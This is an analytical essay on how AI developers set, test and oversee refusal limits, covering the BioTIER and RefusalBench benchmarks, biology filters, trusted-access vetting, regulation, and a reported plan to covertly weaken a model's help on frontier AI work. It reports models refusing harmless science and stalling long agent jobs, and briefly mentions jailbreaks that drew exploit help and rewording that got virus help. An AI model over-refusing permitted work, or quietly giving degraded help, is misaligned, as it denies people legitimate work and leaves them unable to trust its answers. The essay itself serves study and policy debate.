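Who is asking matters less for some questions, because almost nobody needs instructions for getting round the controls on a dangerous pathogen, and almost anybody may ask how vaccines work. In BioTIER, SecureBio's test of refusals, Marshall and colleagues separate these from the questions in between by dividing 542 prompts into three tiers, each with its own rule for access. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts, and each prompt went through three rounds of expert review.

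| Tier | Prompts | What it covers | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow set of the highest-risk topics | No general users; only biosecurity evaluators who pass extra vetting |
| Biomedical DURC | 149 | Dual-use research knowledge with notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including general questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

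The specialists varied the tone, length and directness of the prompts so that a model could not do well just by reacting to alarming words. They also wanted developers to agree on limits, because otherwise a person can collect from several models what no single model would provide.

Marshall and colleagues found models at fault in both directions. Some freely gave out high-risk information, while others refused harmless science.

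The middle tier is the only one where the right response depends on who is asking. A model should refuse these questions from the general public but answer them for a verified virologist. The main score treats every user as a member of the public, so it counts a refusal as correct in the top two tiers.

This matters when a scientist uses an ordinary account. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 95 percent of the 398 hazardous prompts in July, so it answered the equivalent of about 20. Even if all 20 came from the middle tier, it refused at least 129 of the 149 prompts in that tier, or about 87 percent. It therefore protected the public very well, but refused most of the questions that Marshall and colleagues think a verified researcher should be able to ask. Interpreting the prompts better would not solve this, because their text does not establish who is asking.

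### Why the refusal rate misleads

A high refusal rate can mean that a model detects dangerous requests well, or that it refuses biology requests in general. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) designed a test to separate the two. They work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence and had noticed that one AI provider would refuse a routine prompt that another answered well.

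Their 141 prompts form 47 groups of three. Each group poses the same protein-design task for three targets. The benign target is a human protein with no known biosecurity concern, the borderline one comes from a more hazardous or high-priority pathogen, and the dual-use one involves a listed agent, a toxin or an organism that needs the highest level of containment. If a model answers the benign prompt but refuses the dual-use one, the change of target probably explains the refusal.

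In May 2026, the researchers gave each prompt to 19 models five times, with the same short instruction to be a helpful research assistant. Three other AI models classified the responses. Outright refusals ranged from 0.1 percent of responses for the most permissive model to 94.6 percent for the strictest. The researchers also used a separate set of 15 prompts that every model should refuse, and three models failed to do so.

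To measure how well a model separates the tiers, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J, a statistic that medical researchers often apply to diagnostic tests. In this setting it is

J = share of dangerous prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A perfect J is 1, and a model that refuses dual-use and benign prompts equally often scores 0. Suppose one model refuses 90 percent of the dual-use prompts and 85 percent of the benign ones, while another refuses 80 percent and 5 percent. The first has the higher refusal rate, but its J is 0.05, compared with 0.75 for the second.

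In the test, Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by overall refusals but had the highest J, at 0.787. Claude Opus 4.7 was no better than earlier versions at detecting dual-use prompts, and its J was 65 percent lower, probably because it refused more of the harmless ones. Half of the 18 leading models also tended to warn about a dual-use request and then help with it anyway, which a count of refusals doesn't measure.

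The company that provided a model mattered far more for refusals than where that company was based. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as through the others, but so few models were involved that the plausible range is wide, from about 6 to 78 times. Of Anthropic's refusals, 99.8 percent carried the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues think this points to a few standard refusals built into the service rather than case-by-case decisions by the model.

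They also changed the general instruction given to five of the models. The refusal rates of the two Claude models moved by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three moved by 27 to 87 points. Nobody had checked whether the claims in the new instructions were true. A model that responds this strongly to unverified context may be easier for honest researchers to work with, but it is also easier to mislead.

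RefusalBench is also limited because it assigns tiers mainly from official lists and database labels, and a scientist may want to work on a listed toxin to find a treatment. A high J therefore shows that a model recognises hazardous subjects, but not that it can recognise hazardous purposes. A high J may not last either, given that Grok 4.20 had become noticeably more permissive on BioTIER by July.

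The difference between refusing well and refusing often matters especially when an AI agent runs a long series of scientific tasks. Weidener and colleagues cite a test of protein-design tools in which three of six leading models refused every task. Even a low refusal rate can stop a long job. If a model refuses 5 percent of steps at random and each refusal ends the job, a 20-step job finishes only about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰).

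### Fable 5's biology filter

Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's first biology filter broad because its tests suggested that the model could significantly help a malicious user. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that switching users to a weaker model quickly caused a backlash among AI researchers.

The August revision cut these switches by about 85 percent in Anthropic's tests. It mainly stopped switches on questions that are harmless no matter who asks them, such as requests to interpret laboratory results or explain symptoms.

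Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The revision could not exempt questions from this rerouting when their danger depends on what the person will do with the answer.

To explain how medicine can require dangerous materials, Anthropic cites captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by studying snake venom. A month later, the company published five cases of possible misuse, one of which involved a researcher studying venoms to design medicines. If a classifier blocked all such work, it would obstruct future drugs like captopril, but allowing the work would also help someone looking for a poison.

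The 85 percent figure measures how many biology questions no longer trigger a switch, not how many of the remaining switches affect legitimate scientists, though the excluded subjects suggest that many do. In late August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirmed that biology and chemistry researchers would still be limited to the Opus models while the company worked with the US government on a way to give life scientists access to its stronger Mythos models.

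### Checking the person first

Text alone often can't distinguish a legitimate scientist from a dangerous one, so developers have started to check who users are before the conversation begins. In April 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life scientists. At first, only organisations in the United States were eligible. They had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users in secure settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. In September, OpenAI opened access to eligible organisations worldwide, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

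According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, an applicant must have authority to represent their organisation, verify the organisation, and describe the research and its intended use. OpenAI then decides which of two tiers the organisation qualifies for. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. It uses an existing model and has stricter monitoring. The Research tier is for more advanced biology and includes a newer model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of organisations can use.

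Approval covers particular users and the organisation's internal work, and those users may not share access with outsiders. At American universities without a business agreement, the head of a laboratory can apply on its behalf. An address at an approved university is not enough, because approval for one laboratory does not cover others.

OpenAI has a separate route for organisations that want to use its ordinary models for biology, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI says it considers biosafety and security controls before giving an institution a less restricted service. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

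Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations, and life scientists apply through its Life Sciences Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, this is the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.2, so an approved laboratory gets the public model with fewer restrictions. The programme also relaxes the biology safeguards on Opus and Sonnet, which can matter more to a biologist than the choice between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. On one test of protein design, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent and Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 82.6 percent.

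With trusted access, an AI company can consider much of what a research reviewer does, including the applicant's employer, the purpose of the work and the safety of the laboratory. But a grant reviewer considers one project and can ask for changes. An AI company approves an organisation for a range of future work, and the organisation's scientists can then ask anything the remaining filters permit. The organisation still needs its own committee to decide whether an experiment is wise.

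Verification might make the filter in the earlier illustration more accurate. Suppose that 4,000 of the 5,000 harmless requests it blocks come from scientists whom the developer could verify, and that all 10 dangerous requests come from other people. If the filter lets the verified scientists through, 4,000 legitimate questions get an answer. It then blocks 1,010 requests, of which about 1 percent are dangerous, five times the previous share. But if one of the dangerous requests comes from a verified scientist, the filter will let that through too.

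### When the verified scientist is the risk

Anthropic concluded from its five cases that trusted access is the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities. The cases support the claim that a text filter isn't enough. They also cast doubt on whether credentials are enough, because all five involved working scientists.

Some of these scientists might well have passed a check that required only a real institution, professional training and a plausible medical purpose, but their location would have excluded them. If a researcher at an approved American laboratory had described the same painkiller project, the verifier would have had little reason to refuse. Checking location can keep out some state weapons programmes, but it also excludes many civilian scientists in the same countries and can't detect a dangerous project elsewhere.

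Wrongly approving a biologist may also do more harm than failing to catch a dangerous request from a novice, because the biologist may already have the equipment and samples to act on the answer. Trusted access therefore gives the most capable help to people who are more able to use it. Medical research needs this, but it means the check has to be good at detecting the rare scientist who shouldn't have access. No published test appears to measure how well any of these programmes does so.

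People who were never approved can also end up with approved access. Anthropic found that customers of the unauthorised service continued to reach Claude through partners that kept no record of their conversations. OpenAI bans sharing access, but it has to detect violations to enforce the ban. Both companies therefore keep monitoring people after approving them, much as the US rules required research oversight to continue after a grant.

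The checks favour established institutions. An independent scientist or a small company may do careful work without a compliance department, and OpenAI's plan for academic laboratories is open only to US universities. GovAI might welcome some of these exclusions, since it worries about accidents in places without proper safety systems. But however strict the check on institutions is, nobody can tell a careless small laboratory from a careful one without looking at the laboratory itself.

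Scientists also have to give up some privacy. Anthropic requires users of its Mythos models to let it keep their data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. A drug company may not want an outside firm to store unpublished results for that long. Anthropic is developing an alternative that would run automated monitoring on records kept in the customer's own systems. Until that is ready, the only customers who can use Mythos 5.2 without Anthropic retaining their data are certain cybersecurity customers who already have such an arrangement.

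## Who sets the limits and who checks them

An AI company that vets scientists applies its own rules. OpenAI, for example, limits its special access programme for biology to selected institutions that have a service agreement with it, so the same company sells the service, sets the criteria and judges the applicants.

Nobody had that much control over the bird flu papers. The funder, the advisory board, the journal editors and the Dutch government each had a say, and the authors could answer the board in person. The board published the arguments of both its majority and its minority, though the public never saw the classified briefing that board members received.

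With a hosted model, one company writes the policy, trains the filters that apply it millions of times, and decides whether they work well enough. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns corporate customers that Anthropic sets the scope and sensitivity of Fable 5's filters without any real public governance. People whose requests the filters block may get no explanation and have nobody to appeal to. In June 2026, Anthropic planned to limit some answers without telling the user.

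### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, the company's name for a model card. In one paragraph of the card, Anthropic explained that the model would give deliberately weaker help with "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. The examples included designing AI chips and building the systems that train a large model. Fable 5 would keep answering these requests without showing users a notice. When a filter caught a cybersecurity or biology question, by contrast, users saw a notice that a weaker model had taken over.

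Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original description of the methods. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activity, or make small changes to its weights. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, or 3 in every 10,000 requests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company set the limits because it worried about speeding up other developers, whose models might pose similar risks without similar safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models.

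Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Jonathon Ready, who trains small models for a travel app, pointed out that a programmer who got a bad answer couldn't tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden policy had interfered. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the visible filters were frustrating but within Anthropic's power to use. Goldman's (2026) *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* reports that he called the hidden limits "appalling".

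Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested it would hinder people who apply AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease. That seems less likely, since Anthropic says its filters narrowly target the development of frontier models.

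Howard's objection is harder to answer. A company gains little commercially by refusing to help with a weapon, but this rule protected Anthropic from competitors and perhaps also protected the public. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, considers even the competitive motive legitimate but calls the concealment a serious mistake.

Anthropic backed down within two days and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its promise to send flagged requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and show users every time this happens. Programmers who connect their own software to the model would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be stronger and takes longer to build. It had chosen hidden limits because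 it could aim them more narrowly and launch sooner, with very few false alarms. It warned that the visible version might block more harmless requests at first.

The restriction stayed, although Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it. Users gained notice and a category of refusal, but no right to have a person reconsider. Notice is still useful because someone who knows about a block can use another tool or complain, and complaints help the developer find false refusals. The critics could object only because Anthropic had disclosed the policy in the system card. Without that disclosure, outsiders would have had trouble detecting a change that affected three requests in 10,000.

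### What the existing checks cover

Anthropic writes its own system cards and ran most of the tests for this one. Outside evaluators contribute to its launch decisions, but the company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgment about how a new model changes the risks.

Government institutes provide a more independent check. Anthropic gave CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute several versions of its classifiers before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the institutes' testers found weaknesses before and after release. However, the testers worked under agreements with the company, and this kind of testing mainly shows how well a filter enforces a rule. A filter might reliably block every question about snake venom, but a drug researcher could still argue that it should allow most of them. SecureBio's tests do compare a model's refusals with experts' views of what it should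 answer, but SecureBio can't make a developer change anything.

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can demand documents, get access to a model for testing, order the developer to reduce a risk, and fine the developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These duties concern how a developer assesses and manages risk, and do not list questions that a model must refuse. But if a weak filter created a serious risk, the Commission could presumably order the developer to strengthen it.

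The Commission's AI Office has few people for this work. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the office had 145 staff in July, with 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

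In the United States, the main binding rules come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* explains that California chose disclosure over restrictions on what models can do. These laws can expose a careless developer, but developers still decide which questions their models refuse.

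Federal policy is less consistent. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the scheme authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

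Ten days later, the government imposed the export controls that took Fable 5 offline. Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known US use of such controls. Anthropic says that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. The government lifted the controls after working with the company on a stricter filter. Officials thus influenced what a public model refuses, without an agreed standard for when a jailbreak justifies government action.

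| Check | What it covers | Does it reach the rules on refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| System cards | The developer's tests, safeguards and judgments about risk | It describes them in as much detail as the developer chooses |
| Government testing institutes | A model's abilities and the strength of its safeguards | Mainly how well the developer enforces its own rules |
| Outside groups such as SecureBio | Which test questions a model answers or refuses | Yes, but with no power to change them |
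| EU AI Act duties on general-purpose models | The developer's management of serious risks | Indirectly, through orders to reduce a risk |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Safety frameworks and incident reports | No, the developer sets them |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary government access before release | No |
| US export controls on Fable 5 | Access by foreign nationals | In practice yes, through the stricter filter |

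Congress may replace parts of this system. A House draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would also override state laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies. OpenAI has proposed turning the state laws into a single federal standard and strengthening CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). After November's midterm elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to continue and a federal standard to remain a possibility.

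### Whether developers should share one line

The best argument for common rules is that a person can take a refused question to another company. Suppose that three services refuse a dangerous question with probabilities r₁, r₂ and r₃. If they decide independently, someone who tries all three gets no answer with probability

P(all refuse) = r₁ × r₂ × r₃

With invented refusal rates of 95, 90 and 50 percent, the chance that all three companies refuse a harmful request is about 43 percent, if their refusals are independent. Raising the strictest company's rate to 99 percent increases this only to about 45 percent, while raising the most lenient company's rate to 90 percent increases it to about 77 percent. A careful company can therefore do little more by itself, and may lose customers by trying. A common minimum standard would help most where safeguards are weakest, but it would not affect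 open models already in circulation.

Developers have so far agreed more about process than about what to refuse. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Soares reports that X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and that Meta did not sign. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft its scale for grading jailbreaks. A shared scale would help companies and governments agree on how serious a failure is, but each company could still decide for itself which answers to forbid. Anthropic also wants binding regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Anthropic would benefit if its competitors had to bear similar costs, but good rules would also benefit those competitors' users.

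Publishing detailed limits could also help people evade them by rewording their requests, as happened when Claude helped with a virus project once its write-ups spoke of a loss of function. Broad categories reveal much less. Anthropic has already published four for cybersecurity, from the most clearly dangerous uses to the most clearly harmless. A developer could publish the categories with a few examples and show the exact thresholds and training data only to an outside reviewer.

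If the government decided which questions a model must refuse, it would raise a free-speech problem that private rules do not. The First Amendment restrains the US government, so Anthropic may decline to answer a question that Congress perhaps could not forbid it to answer. American courts are especially reluctant to let officials stop speech in advance. Whether a model's output counts as speech, and if so whose, is a difficult legal question, but users also have an interest in receiving information. The government's advice on the bird flu papers was only a recommendation, and US research policy works mostly through conditions on grants, which a scientist can turn down. A law requiring refusals would leave the developer no such choice, and a later government could extend it from pathogens to subjects it found embarrassing.

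### What research oversight can lend

A board couldn't review every answer, but it could review the policy. It could read the rules, examine a sample of blocked and permitted requests, and publish its findings without details that would help an attacker. Anthropic consulted experts before it rewrote Fable 5's biology rules in August, but its announcement doesn't name them or report any disagreements. The NSABB's published reasons are more useful because readers can see which predictions board members disagreed about and check them against later events.

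Appeals are more practical than the volume of requests suggests. In the earlier illustration, a filter blocked about 5,000 harmless requests in 10 million. If users appealed 2 percent of those blocks and each appeal took ten minutes, a reviewer would need about 17 hours. Hard cases would take longer, and attackers would appeal too, partly to learn what the filter allows. A developer might therefore offer full appeals only to people whose identity it has checked, and give everyone else a brief reason for the block and a way to report a mistake.

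Reviewers should also not gain from the decision. The 2024 US policy required this for the riskiest pathogen projects, but biology had not always met the standard, since the NIH had funded both bird flu teams and also ran the NSABB. An AI company can benefit from limits that are too loose or too strict, because false refusals annoy paying customers and limits on frontier research hold back rivals. An outside reviewer would need to look for both kinds of bias and have an income that didn't depend on the company's approval.

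Copying research oversight too closely would also bring its delays. The NSABB's first review took five and a half weeks. If a faulty filter let through five dangerous answers a day, about 190 would get out in that time. A developer should therefore be able to fix a fault at once and have outsiders examine the change afterwards.

Its criteria would also need to be more precise, because nobody could train a consistent filter on a phrase as vague as the "non-trivial" likelihood in the 2026 US policy. Developers already have to write examples of what a classifier should allow and block. A review board could rule on a few hundred of these, which would give developers clearer guidance than another general definition and give critics specific decisions to dispute.
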